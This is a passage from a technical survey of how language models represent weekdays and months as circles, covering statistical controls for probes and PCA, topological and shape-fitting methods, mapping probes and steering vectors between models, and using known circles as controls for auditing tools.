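| One plane, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.3% | 1 in 20 million |
| Ten planes in one layer | 10 | 2.7% | 1 in 2 million |
| Four planes in each of 32 layers | 128 | 30% | 1 in 156,000 |
| Four planes in each of 1,000 SAE clusters | 4,000 | almost certain | 1 in 5,000 |

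These figures are a worst case, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their planes aren't independent, and most SAE clusters have nothing to do with weekdays. Even so, a researcher who looks through a hundred plots for a weekday ring has a fair chance of finding one by luck, but the same search for months is quite safe. Accepting a ring with one pair of neighbours swapped raises the odds for a single plane to 8 in 360, or 1 in 45, for days, but only to about 1 in 1.5 million for months.

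One remedy is to avoid choosing a plane, as Gupta and colleagues did by finding the shortest route through the day averages. If the days had no order, the chance of the route following the calendar in all three of their models would be 1 in 360³, or about 1 in 47 million.

### How a probe can manufacture a circle

Let m₁ to m₇ be the average activations for the seven days, and t₁ to t₇ the places on the circle where the researcher wants them. A probe multiplies each activation by a matrix A and adds a constant b, so a perfect fit requires

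A mᵢ + b = tᵢ for every day i.

Subtracting Monday's equation from the other six removes b:

A(mᵢ − m₁) = tᵢ − t₁.

A linear probe Ax + b can map the averages for the seven days, m₁ to m₇, to any target points t₁ to t₇ if the six differences mᵢ − m₁ are linearly independent. The averages are then called affinely independent, which is possible in six or more dimensions and almost always true in a space of 4,096. In that case, some matrix A satisfies A(mᵢ − m₁) = tᵢ − t₁ for every day, and setting b = t₁ − A m₁ completes the fit. This works for any ordering of the days, so the same kind of probe could place them in alphabetical order just as well. For twelve months, eleven dimensions are enough.

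Reducing the activations to a few principal components limits this freedom. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to n averages using k components, and repeats this for every possible assignment of the labels to places on the circle. On average, the probe explains exactly k/(n − 1) of the targets' variation. The n centred values of each target coordinate form a vector in n − 1 dimensions, and its squared length, averaged over all the reassignments, is spread evenly across those dimensions. The k components cover k of them.

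| Components | Days explained with meaningless labels | Months explained with meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 6 | 100% | 55% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

Engels et al. and Feucht et al. both used five components, which restricts the probe reasonably well for months but only weakly for days. In practice the probes had less freedom than the table suggests, because some components vary with other factors, such as the duration in the question. The probe can also fail, as it did for Feucht et al. at the last token in layer 18.

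### Controls for a probe

The most direct control is to refit the probe with the days in the wrong order. Seven days have only 360 distinct circular orders, so a researcher can try them all and check that the calendar order fits best. For months, a few thousand random orders are enough. A wrong order can also fit well because of real structure in the activations. If they contain a component that completes two cycles a week, the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday will also form a circle. Real calendar circles do have extra structure of this kind. Prieto and colleagues found that the months rise and fall along a third principal component.

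Testing the probe on new prompts can reveal whether it has fitted quirks of particular sentences. Whole templates should be kept out of training for this purpose, because two prompts from the same template share most of their wording. The test can't detect an order that the probe has manufactured, because new sentences about Monday have nearly the same average activation as the old ones. A probe that puts Monday next to Thursday in training will do so again in the test. Gupta and colleagues also collected web excerpts of the same length ending in other capitalised words, to control for patterns that aren't specific to weekdays.

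A stricter test is to fit the probe on only some of the values, such as nine of the months, and check whether the rest land in their correct places on the circle. If the circle were an artefact of the fitting, there would be no reason to expect this. The sine-wave probe of Štefánik and colleagues passed this kind of test for all but one of the days and one of the months. Removing a few of the seven days leaves little to fit the probe on, so the test works better for months, and better still for numbers or dates.

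### Why PCA can bend a line into a horseshoe

Finding the days in calendar order rules out a random arrangement, but it doesn't show that they form a closed loop. In a model where the week starts on Monday and ends on Sunday, each day's vector could be the previous day's plus a step of length 1, with every step at right angles to all the others. Monday and Sunday would then be the two days furthest apart.

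PCA still turns this open sequence into waves. For n items in such a sequence, component k gives item i a value proportional to

cos(πk(i − ½)/n).

The first component is half a wave, falling steadily from Monday to Sunday. The second is a full wave, high at both ends and low in the middle. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect. In a closed version of the week, the squared distance between days d steps apart is instead d(7 − d)/7, which makes Sunday and Monday neighbours.

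| | Open week | Closed week |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar order around the plane? | yes | yes |
| Calendar order is the shortest closed route? | yes | yes |
| Variation in the first component | 63% | 33% |
| Variation in the second component | 17% | 33% |
| Angle from Sunday to Monday | 129° | 51° |
| Smallest angle between neighbours | 17° | 51° |

Both weeks pass the tests of order, including the shortest route, and have the same separability index (1.95 bits), so none of these tests distinguishes them. They differ in the gap between the last day and the first, and in the balance between the two components. The weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B looks closed by both measures, with neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart and similar shares of the variation in its two components.

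The twentieth-century years in GPT-2 were thought to form a ring until Modell and colleagues found that they follow an open curve. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, both circles and open curves consist of waves, so finding waves is not enough to establish a cycle.

Similar waves appear in any long series that changes smoothly, and some researchers call them phantom oscillations. Their periods depend on how much of the series the researcher includes, while a genuine period stays the same when the range changes. For 100 numbers, the model above gives waves with periods of 200, 100 and 67, and for 200 numbers it gives 400, 200 and 133.

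By this standard, the period of 10 in language models is much less likely to be an artefact than the period of 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to the numbers from 0 to 99, so the circle with period 100 went round exactly once, and a smooth open curve could produce the same wave. A smooth curve would not explain a peak at period 10. Fu and colleagues proved that even a genuine peak doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the last digit.

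### Persistent homology

Persistent homology is a method for finding loops in a set of points without using labels or projecting the points onto a plane. The researcher picks a distance, joins every pair of points closer than that, and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all joined to one another. The resulting shape is called a Vietoris–Rips complex, and the researcher tracks how it changes as the distance increases.

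With seven days on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days join up and form a loop when the distance reaches 0.87. At 1.56, days two steps apart join as well, but none of the filled triangles covers the centre, so the hole remains. At 1.95 every pair is joined and the hole disappears. The loop is "born" at 0.87 and "dies" at 1.95, and a long life relative to its birth distance suggests that it isn't noise. Twelve months give a loop that lasts longer by this measure, from 0.52 to 1.73. The open week never produces a loop, because its days join up in the same order as points on a line.

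In a real model, the days also differ in ways unrelated to the calendar. If each day has an extra part of length 1 in a direction of its own, the loop lasts only from 1.66 to 2.41, and the ratio of its death to its birth falls from 2.25 to 1.45. Applying PCA first can reduce this problem, but the researcher must then choose components again.

*Hidden Holes* (2024) applies persistent homology to language models' activations for whole sentences. It counts the holes in each layer as a measure of complexity and tracks the count during training. There appears to be no published test of the method on weekday or month activations.

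Finding a loop also doesn't identify the variable it follows. In activations for sentences about appointments, a loop could follow the day, the hour or the month. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) addresses this with a method called CIRCOL. The researcher supplies a list of circular variables that might explain the loops. CIRCOL works out how many times each variable goes round each loop, then selects the smoothest set of variables that accounts for all the loops. It also flags variables that don't go round any loop, and loops that no variable explains. Grande and Meilă tested it on synthetic data, molecular simulations and recordings of brain cells that track the direction of an animal's head, but its use on language models remains a proposal.

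### Comparing a circle with other shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the question into a contest between shapes. The researcher describes each candidate by the distances it implies. On a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, two dates that are δ apart the shorter way round should be 2 sin(πδ) apart. The method finds the linear map W into three dimensions that best reproduces these distances, then measures the error on prompts kept out of the fit:

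stress = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

A stress of 0 is a perfect match. There were seven candidates, including a line, a semicircle, a circle and a set of equally distant clusters. The prompts described three people doing something on different dates and asked, for instance, who did it first. Another set used twentieth-century events, such as the day Pius X became Pope. These are the scores for instruction-tuned models, converted from logarithms:

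| Model | Dates: circle | Dates: semicircle | Events: circle | Events: semicircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.110 | 0.131 | 0.188 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.104 | 0.117 | 0.181 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.074 | 0.093 | 0.199 | 0.154 |

Among the candidate shapes, the circle ranked first for dates and the semicircle for events, which is further evidence that years form an open curve. The results are also evidence for a loop of dates in models that generate text, including Qwen, a family that the earlier calendar studies had not covered. But the margins for dates are small, and a linear map can recover more than one shape from the same activations when these bend through several dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues therefore resampled the data 500 times and compared the rankings to separate the candidates.

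The best of seven shapes can still be a poor fit. Shuffling the labels raised the stress for dates in Qwen from about 0.05 to 0.43. For times of day, where the circle also fit best, it raised the stress only from 0.35 to 0.38. Qwen's circle of hours was therefore barely better than a fit to meaningless labels, although the paper treats the shuffled results as evidence that the method doesn't impose a structure.

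These shuffles also seem to have moved labels between individual prompts. For seasons, the best shape was four equally distant clusters. Renaming the seasons would have left that fit unchanged, but it collapsed under the shuffle. The control therefore shows that the activations carry the label, but it doesn't test the calendar order against other orders. Using many dates doesn't fully protect against artefacts either, because Gemma 2 2B has far more dimensions (2,304) than a year has dates (at most 366). The safest split keeps every prompt for some dates out of the fit.

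Better evidence came from an intervention. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise at the date's token within the dimensions the method had found reduced accuracy. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

### Learning the shape from the data

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which doesn't require the researcher to propose a shape. The researcher supplies only a value z, such as a year, for each activation x. The probe treats the activation as a sum, x = φ(z) + everything else, and estimates the curve φ in two stages.

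1. Find a smooth function f(z) that a linear probe can predict from the activation as accurately as possible. Then find another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

2. For each function, use regression to find the direction u along which the activations vary with it. The curve is φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

If the months lie on a circle, the first two functions the analysis finds should be a sine and a cosine, without the researcher specifying them. This is evidence of a cycle only if the researcher starts from functions that can end at a different value from where they began. Periodic functions always return to their starting value, and so do the closed splines that researchers draw through the day averages.

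The method assumes that the rest of the sentence is independent of z, which fails if, for example, the prompts about December also mention snow more often. It also needs far more activations than dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model, unless PCA first reduces the number of dimensions. Smoothness restricts f very little when z takes only seven values, so the method suits dates better than weekdays.

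Modell tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and with 17,381 places in the United States. The first function for time was almost the year itself. Adding points from the fitted curve to the activations shifted the release years the model gave. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14, and there was none from layer 20 on. Neither concept is cyclic, so it is still unclear how well the method recovers a known circle.

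| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | activations | planes of high variation | an open sequence looks curved or periodic |
| Circular probe | labels and their places on a circle | a plane | it can produce any order |
| Supervised multi-dimensional scaling | labels and candidate shapes | a score for each shape | the winner may still fit badly |
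| Manifold Probe | labels and a family of smooth functions | a curve in activation space | too few values or prompts |
| Persistent homology | distances between activations | loops and how long they last | a loop has no label |

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights is a good control for the whole procedure. It assigns each day an unrelated vector, so PCA should show calendar order only by chance. An unrestricted probe would still produce a perfect circle, so getting one from the trained model is not evidence of a real circle. No results of this test appear to have been published for weekday or month circles. The nearest evidence is that Janiak and colleagues found stable regions, a different property, only in trained networks.

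### A checklist for an unfamiliar model

1. Choose the prompts, token position, layers and planes before looking at any plots. Use months as well as days, because their order is so much harder to get by luck.

2. Put every day or month into the same sentences and average the activations for each. Read them at the word's own token.

3. Look for calendar order without using the labels, either in the chosen planes or along the shortest closed route. Multiply the odds for one plane by the number of planes searched.

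4. Check that the circle closes. December should be about as far from January as January is from February, and the two components should hold similar shares of the variation.

5. If a probe is needed, give it two or three components. Compare its fit with all 360 orders of the days, or with a few thousand orders of the months.

6. Freeze the plane and test it on new templates. Then refit it without some of the months and see where they land.

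7. Repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and on an ordered concept that doesn't repeat, such as years. If either of them also gives a closed circle, the fault lies in the analysis.

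## Can a known circle help carry a tool from one model to another?

Each model has its own axes, so a steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B would point in an arbitrary direction in Mistral 7B, even though both models' activations have 4,096 numbers. To reuse the vector, a researcher needs a map between the two spaces. Both models have a weekday circle, but aligning the two circles would determine only a tiny part of that map. The studies that have carried tools between models relied on thousands of ordinary words or sentences instead.

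### Fitting a map from shared inputs

The usual method starts by running the same inputs, such as a list of words, through both models. The researcher records each model's activation for every word and subtracts that model's average. This gives each word i two vectors, xᵢ from the familiar model and yᵢ from the new one. The researcher then looks for a single matrix that maps every xᵢ close to yᵢ.

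Least squares allows any matrix W and minimises the total squared error:

Σ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Such a map can rotate, stretch and shear. Between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions it has 16.8 million entries, so it can fit a short list of words perfectly and be useless for every other word. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalizing large entries.

Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same error but allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all lengths and angles unchanged. For such a matrix R, expanding the square gives

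‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 yᵢ·Rxᵢ

Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that makes the sum of yᵢ·Rxᵢ as large as possible. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection Vᵀ, a stretch S along the axes, and another rotation or reflection U:

Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ = USVᵀ

Dropping the stretch gives the answer, R = UVᵀ.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use the same formula for models of different widths. The map can match no more directions than the narrower model has. It also can't match more than the number of reference words minus one, because subtracting the average removes one direction.

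Relative representations, a method from Moschella and colleagues, describe each activation by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference activations, called anchors, in the same model. Rotating a model's whole space doesn't change these similarities, so a researcher can compare descriptions from two models without fitting a map between them. For example, with the seven days as anchors on a perfect circle, Tuesday's similarities to Monday through Sunday are 0.62, 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90 and −0.22, however the circle is rotated.

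### What the circle adds to the fit

Engels and colleagues describe the days as clustering at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon. Suppose a researcher has found the weekday plane in two models and knows which point is which day. The heptagon has a radius of 2 and Monday at 0 degrees in the first model, and a radius of 3 and Monday at 40 degrees in the second. If the days run the same way round, the sum Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ equals 21 times a rotation by 40 degrees. The stretch S is therefore 21 in both directions, and dropping it leaves the rotation. Rotating the first heptagon and enlarging it by 3/2 then matches it to the second. If the days run in opposite directions, the formula gives a reflection instead of a rotation.

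This fit needs only matching pairs and doesn't depend on the days forming a circle. Seven unrelated words, such as "guitar" and "tax", would provide as many pairs as seven days. Random words may even work better, because they differ in topic, tone and part of speech, while days are similar in most respects, so random words cover more of what a model represents.

The circular shape also gives a quick check on whether a rotation could be enough to align two models, because a rotation keeps a circle circular, while a general linear map can turn it into an ellipse. Llama-3.1-8B's weekday ring is only about 8% longer in one direction than in the other, judging by the variation in its two components. If another model's ring were three times as long as it is wide, no rotation could match the two.

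The shape also allows a partial match without labels. Labels are usually available, since both models accept the word "Monday" as input, but they would be missing if an automated search returned two rings and nobody knew what either represented. A regular heptagon has 14 symmetries, seven rotations and seven reflections, so the shape leaves 14 ways to pair one model's days with the other's. For the twelve months there are 24.

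One extra point removes most of this ambiguity. In Mistral's weekday ring, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday. If the new model has the same extra point, only two of the 14 pairings remain possible, the correct one and the reflection that swaps Saturday with Sunday and leaves Wednesday in place. "Winter", which lies between December and January, narrows the pairings for months in the same way.

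Riemenschneider and Frank worked out a similar reduction for their bilingual networks. Training on subtraction as well as addition cuts the permitted relabellings from 12,656 to 112, all of which leave zero unchanged because a − a = 0 for every number. The trained networks followed this pattern, with subtraction producing only selective alignment between the two languages.

Real circles are also slightly irregular, so an unusually wide gap between neighbours could identify a particular pair of days. That would work only if the same gap were wide in other models, and the studies of weekday circles haven't compared the gaps. But symmetry isn't the main obstacle, because unlabelled circles for both days and months allow only 14 × 24 = 336 combinations, few enough to try them all.

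### Seven points in 4,096 dimensions

The bigger problem is that the seven days cover only a small part of the activation space. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average of the seven days' activations, which makes the remaining seven vectors add up to zero. Each vector is then minus the sum of the other six, so together they span at most six dimensions, and the circle occupies only two.

A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 independent angles. Matching six directions fixes 24,555 of them, or 0.3%. The weekdays fit equally well however the other 4,090 dimensions are rotated.

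Suppose the auditor wants to carry over a steering vector for flattery. If its direction is unrelated to the weekdays, on average only 6/4,096, or 0.15%, of its squared length lies in the dimensions the weekdays span. The weekdays don't show how to map the rest, and the Procrustes formula sends it to zero. Relative representations have the same limitation, because similarities to the seven centred days give at most six independent numbers. Two activations of equal length that differ only in directions at right angles to all the days have identical relative representations.

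A map between two models fitted on their weekday circles can transfer a weekday probe, but there is no need to, because training a new one takes a few minutes. The map can't transfer a tool for a concept the auditor has no examples of in the new model, which is when a map would be most valuable.

### Richer landmarks

Numbers are better landmarks than weekdays for carrying a tool between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has a line and four circles, and the circles occupy eight dimensions. The helix is also less symmetrical than the weekday circle, because the line fixes the order of the numbers, except that the whole order could be reversed.

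Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found that language models represent the stars on a sphere, a landmark with one more dimension than a circle. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each object into 25 prompts, such as "star atlases X lies close to", and reduced the activations at the last token to their top principal components. For each object, a linear regression fitted to the other 187 then predicted its position in the sky.

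This worked well in six of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. At the best layers, the regression explained 65 to 85% of the variation in position, and the median error was 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predicted positions are usually in roughly the right part of the sky.

Stars have an advantage over weekdays because there are more of them and they are scattered irregularly. A sufficiently accurate star sphere therefore has no symmetries and could be matched without labels. But the sphere is harder to find, and its signal almost disappeared from the top eight components when the prompts were more general, such as "the temperature of X is". A model can also know where the objects are even if the sphere is missing. The sphere was missing in only one of the seven models,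 gpt-oss-120b, which could still give the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly.

| Landmark | Reference points | Most dimensions the points can span | Dimensions of the ideal shape | Ways to match it without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | 7 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Month circle | 12 | 11 | 2 | 24 |
| Number helix, 0 to 99 | 100 | 99 | 8 | 2 |
| Star sphere | 188 | 187 | 3 | 1 |

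If two models had all four landmarks, a researcher would have 307 reference points spanning at most 303 dimensions, about 7% of the dimensions in a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. The shapes account for only 15 of those dimensions. The rest come from differences between individual words, such as "March" also being a verb. These dimensions can help fit a map too, but the researcher would then be aligning the models on a vocabulary, and the shapes would no longer matter.

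Another candidate is a curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, Anthropic's language model. When Claude writes text with a fixed line width, it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the width. Any text with fixed line breaks can be used to study the curve, so no special words are needed. However, the curve has only one underlying variable, and outsiders can't check it because Claude's weights aren't public. To serve as a landmark, it would also have to appear in other developers' models.

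### Studies that carry tools between models

Several studies have moved probes, steering vectors or labelled features from one language model to another, and none of them relied on a circle.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a least-squares map from one model to another using each model's output vectors for 100,000 tokens. These vectors turn a model's last activation into a score for each token. They then applied the map to middle-layer steering vectors for behaviours such as flattery, refusal and a survival instinct. In most cases, steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did. In a similar test, transferred vectors reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models.

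All these transfers were within one model family, whose models share a list of tokens. The study also found that the token vectors of base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models have almost identical geometry, so an auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with its own base model may not need a map.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, carried a whole dictionary of labelled features from one model to another. Their "atlas" is an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features, each with a short description. They ran 500,000 text excerpts through Gemma and a second model, such as GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers kept only the highest value of each feature in each excerpt, then fitted a map between the two sets of values.

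To test the map, they looked for 454 neurons in Llama whose meaning they already knew. They translated a description of each neuron's concept from the atlas into Llama's space and ranked all the neurons in that layer by how well each matched it. The score is 1 if the right neuron always comes first. Procrustes scored 0.97, ordinary linear regression 0.03, and random ranking 0.015.

Steering with translated concepts was less reliable. Puri and colleagues measured how far steering raised the share of outputs about the target concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. Procrustes reached 24% in GPT-2 and 43% at layer 19 of Llama, but 85% when they steered several layers of Llama at once. The labels also keep any faults of the original SAE, and even a good map can't supply a feature that the SAE never recovered.

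### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from the old model to the new one applies to it directly. A probe turns an activation into a score, and it has to travel by a different route. If M converts the new model's activations into the old model's, the probe w has the score

w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h

where h is an activation in the new model. The right probe for the new model is therefore Mᵀw, which uses the reverse map. With a pure rotation the two routes agree. With least squares they generally don't.

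In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two kinds of transfer between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, half full sentences and half the beginnings of the same sentences. They then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment in all six directions between the models.

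Probes carried from one model to another kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker call this a tendency, because nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. The probes' advantage is also partly due to the scale, which has a ceiling that the target's own probes nearly reached. On a scale without that ceiling, the carried probes kept 65 to 79%.

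Suppose someone uses a weekday circle to check a map between two models, and a weekday probe carried by the map identifies the days correctly in the new model. This shows that the map can carry probes for weekdays, but a steering vector carried by the same map could still be much weaker than the original.

### When is a rotation enough?

Murphy and Brostow ran the largest of these comparisons, with 17 language models from five families. They aligned directions for words rather than the activations themselves. Each word's direction is the one at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one family's models to another's.

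At about half depth, steering with a rotated direction made the intended word the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the target model's own direction. Steering also has side effects on other words. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The side effects of the rotated and original directions had a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for a tuned ridge map and zero for a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs of words.

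The rotation recovered about 92% of what the best linear map achieved, which is surprisingly good for a map that can't stretch anything. A step called normalisation partly explains this. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Without this step, a model could stretch its activations in some direction and undo the stretch in the next layer, so the angles between its features would be arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow prove that with normalisation, a layer can undo only a rotation and a change of overall size.

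That fixes the angles within one model, but it doesn't make two models share them. The researchers conjecture that models share angles because they learn about the same world.

Puri and colleagues found a much larger advantage for rotation over least squares, whereas Murphy and Brostow found a small disadvantage. The two comparisons map different things and fit the maps differently. In *Atlas-Alignment*, linear regression got worse as the text grew beyond 100,000 excerpts, which suggests that the fit had a problem other than too little data. It is safest to try both methods and compare them on words left out of the fit.

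### How few reference inputs can work?

| Study | Reference inputs | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Weber and colleagues | 100,000 tokens | least squares |
| Puri and colleagues | 500,000 text excerpts | Procrustes and four others |
| Sadeghi and Becker | 12,800 sentences and half-sentences | ridge regression |
| Murphy and Brostow | 6,000 words between language models | Procrustes and ridge |

These numbers all exceed the 4,097 points needed to span a space of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers may have used more points than they needed. Puri and colleagues refitted their maps on as few as 1,000 excerpts and found that Procrustes kept most of its quality at 50,000.

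A much smaller set worked in another part of Murphy and Brostow's study, which covered models that classify videos. They fitted a rotation on only 139 actions, such as "pushing something from left to right", and it carried directions for 35 other actions between models. Across this test and a similar one fitted on 318 actions, steering made the intended action the model's top answer in 48 to 68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% for shuffled pairs. So the concepts used to fit a map don't have to cover the whole space if they resemble the ones it carries. But the days of the week would supply only seven concepts, and in this study the concepts used for fitting and testing were all actions.

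An auditor usually wants to carry a concept that isn't like the reference inputs. The most relevant evidence is a smaller experiment in the same paper, on vectors for seven personality traits in four instruction-tuned models. The researchers fitted rotations to activations for 6,000 words, leaving out the words for the traits. The carried vectors pushed every testable trait in the right direction and had, on average, 57% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Rotations fitted to a broad vocabulary can therefore carry at least some behavioural concepts that the vocabulary doesn't name.

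Ordinary words are a strong alternative to circles for matching two models. Any two models trained on English share thousands of words, which are as easy to find as weekdays and cover far more of the representation space. Using them also doesn't require finding the plane in which a circle lies. A circle would have a clear advantage only where researchers can't pair up words, such as between models trained on different languages with no dictionary available. Even then, it could only provide a starting point for matching other concepts.

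### Matching layers by depth

Before fitting a map, a researcher has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other. The recent studies mostly match layers by relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker compared layer 14 of 32 in Llama with layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, both about 44% of the way through. Murphy and Brostow used depths of 53% and 87%.

The depth at which a circle appears might give a better match, but it's too imprecise for weekdays. In Llama-3.1-8B the circle is present in most layers, so its depth would rule out few of them. Changes in how a model uses the circle happen at more specific depths. The layer where moving the starting day stops affecting the answer and the layer where a circle for the answer becomes readable could mark stages of a calculation.

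However, researchers have located these points only in Mistral and Llama models with 32 layers, so the results don't show whether the points would fall at the same fraction of the depth in a 48-layer model. The markers also work only in models that can do calendar arithmetic, which excludes GPT-2. The star sphere strengthens with depth and might provide another marker in large models.

A simpler method is to fit a map for every pair of layers and keep the pair whose map works best on held-out words. For two models with 32 layers each, that means 1,024 maps. Precise matching may not be necessary. Puri and colleagues mapped a single layer of Gemma to five layers of Llama, from layer 3 to layer 30, and the quality of the translation barely changed, but steering with the translated concepts improved in later layers, from 27% to 55% on their measure. Within Mistral, the weekday probe in the SAE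 plane still worked two layers from where Engels and colleagues had fitted it.

### A proposed test of circles as anchors

A single literature search found no study that uses calendar or number circles to align two language models, but one may exist. The following experiment is a proposal.

Take three models from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and a Qwen model of similar size. For each pair, fit Procrustes and ridge maps on five sets of reference inputs:

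1. The 7 days and 12 months.
2. The same 19 words and the numbers from 0 to 99.
3. Ordinary words chosen at random, in sets of 19 and 119, with many random draws of each size.
4. 6,000 ordinary words, with no days, months or numbers.
5. The same 6,000 words plus the 119 calendar words and numbers.

A test would use every map to carry over probes and steering vectors for concepts unrelated to time or numbers, such as truthfulness and flattery. It would score each transferred probe or vector as a share of what the target model's own achieves, and repeat the fits with shuffled pairs as a baseline.

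The circles are useful as anchors if the first two sets beat random sets of the same size, or if the fifth set beats the fourth. Neither seems likely, because with 119 points a map covers at most 118 dimensions, and an unrelated direction has on average about 3% of its squared length in those dimensions.

A circle might still be useful for checking a map fitted on other words. One could test this by fitting many maps of varying quality, using different numbers of words and different layers but always leaving out the days and months. One could then measure how accurately each map places the days and months on the new model's circles, and whether this accuracy predicts how well the map carries the truthfulness and flattery tools. The comparison should include each map's accuracy on 19 ordinary words also left out of the fit, since that might be just as good a predictor.

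There is some reason to expect them to predict it better. The month circle probably comes from which words appear near each other in text. Murphy and Brostow measured how similarly different models arrange their words, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement and unrelated arrangements average 0. The models scored 0.78, and still scored 0.72 after the researchers removed what simple co-occurrence statistics could predict. Most of what the models share therefore seems to have another source, so two models could represent the months very similarly and a concept such as flattery less similarly.

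## Can a known circle show whether an auditing tool works?

A known circle could serve as a positive control even though it can't align two whole models, because a control requires only one case where the auditor already knows the right answer. If a tool misses a circle known to be there, either the tool is faulty or the auditor is using it incorrectly. If it finds the circle, it can detect structures of that kind in that model, but it might still miss a secret loyalty.

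A tool that reported a ring for any seven words would pass this test. The auditor therefore also needs a negative control where the tool should find no ring, such as seven unrelated words in an arbitrary order, or the same network with random weights.

The auditor also can't assume that a new model has a weekday circle. They first have to check with another method, such as finding the shortest route through the averages for the seven days. Finding nothing then counts as a failure of the tool only if that route passes through the days in calendar order; otherwise, the auditor learns nothing about the tool.

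The auditor also has to decide what counts as finding the circle. This is easy for a circular probe, which either places the days correctly or doesn't, but harder for an SAE, which can only represent the circle by splitting it across several dictionary entries.

### Capture and tiling

Bhalla and colleagues worked out what it would mean for an SAE to find a curved shape. They treat an activation as a sum of points, each on a different shape. An SAE captures a shape if one small group of entries can rebuild every point on it:

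‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the shape

The sum runs over the same group of at most k entries each time, where k is the dimension of the flat space that contains the shape (2 for a circle, 3 for a sphere).

The alternative is tiling, in which each entry covers only part of the shape. Place cells in the brain work in a similar way, since each one fires only when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where the parts barely overlap, or dilution, where many redundant entries overlap heavily. For the week, the possibilities would look roughly like this:

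| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries used for the week | 2 or 3 | 7 | perhaps 20 or more |
| Active for "Monday" | the whole group | one | several |
| Relations between entries | active together | exclude one another | a mixture |

### A condition for capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a low reconstruction error implies capture under certain conditions. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two entries in the dictionary. Suppose that some group of k entries spans exactly the dimensions of the shape, and that

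μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE then rebuilds every point on the shape with an error of at most λ, an ideal sparse decoder using the same dictionary captures the shape with an error proportional to λ.

The proof compares two ways of building the same point. One uses exact weights c on the right k entries, and the other uses the SAE's own weights z. Both land within λ of each other. Since the entries are nearly at right angles, any weight on entries outside the group would show up as error instead of cancelling out. The total of that stray weight is therefore at most

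Cλ / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

where C depends only on μ and k. Dropping the stray entries adds little error, which leaves the small group doing the work.

For a circle, the condition is μ < 1/3. Real dictionaries easily exceed this limit. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in Mistral 7B by linking entries whose cosine similarity was at least 0.5.

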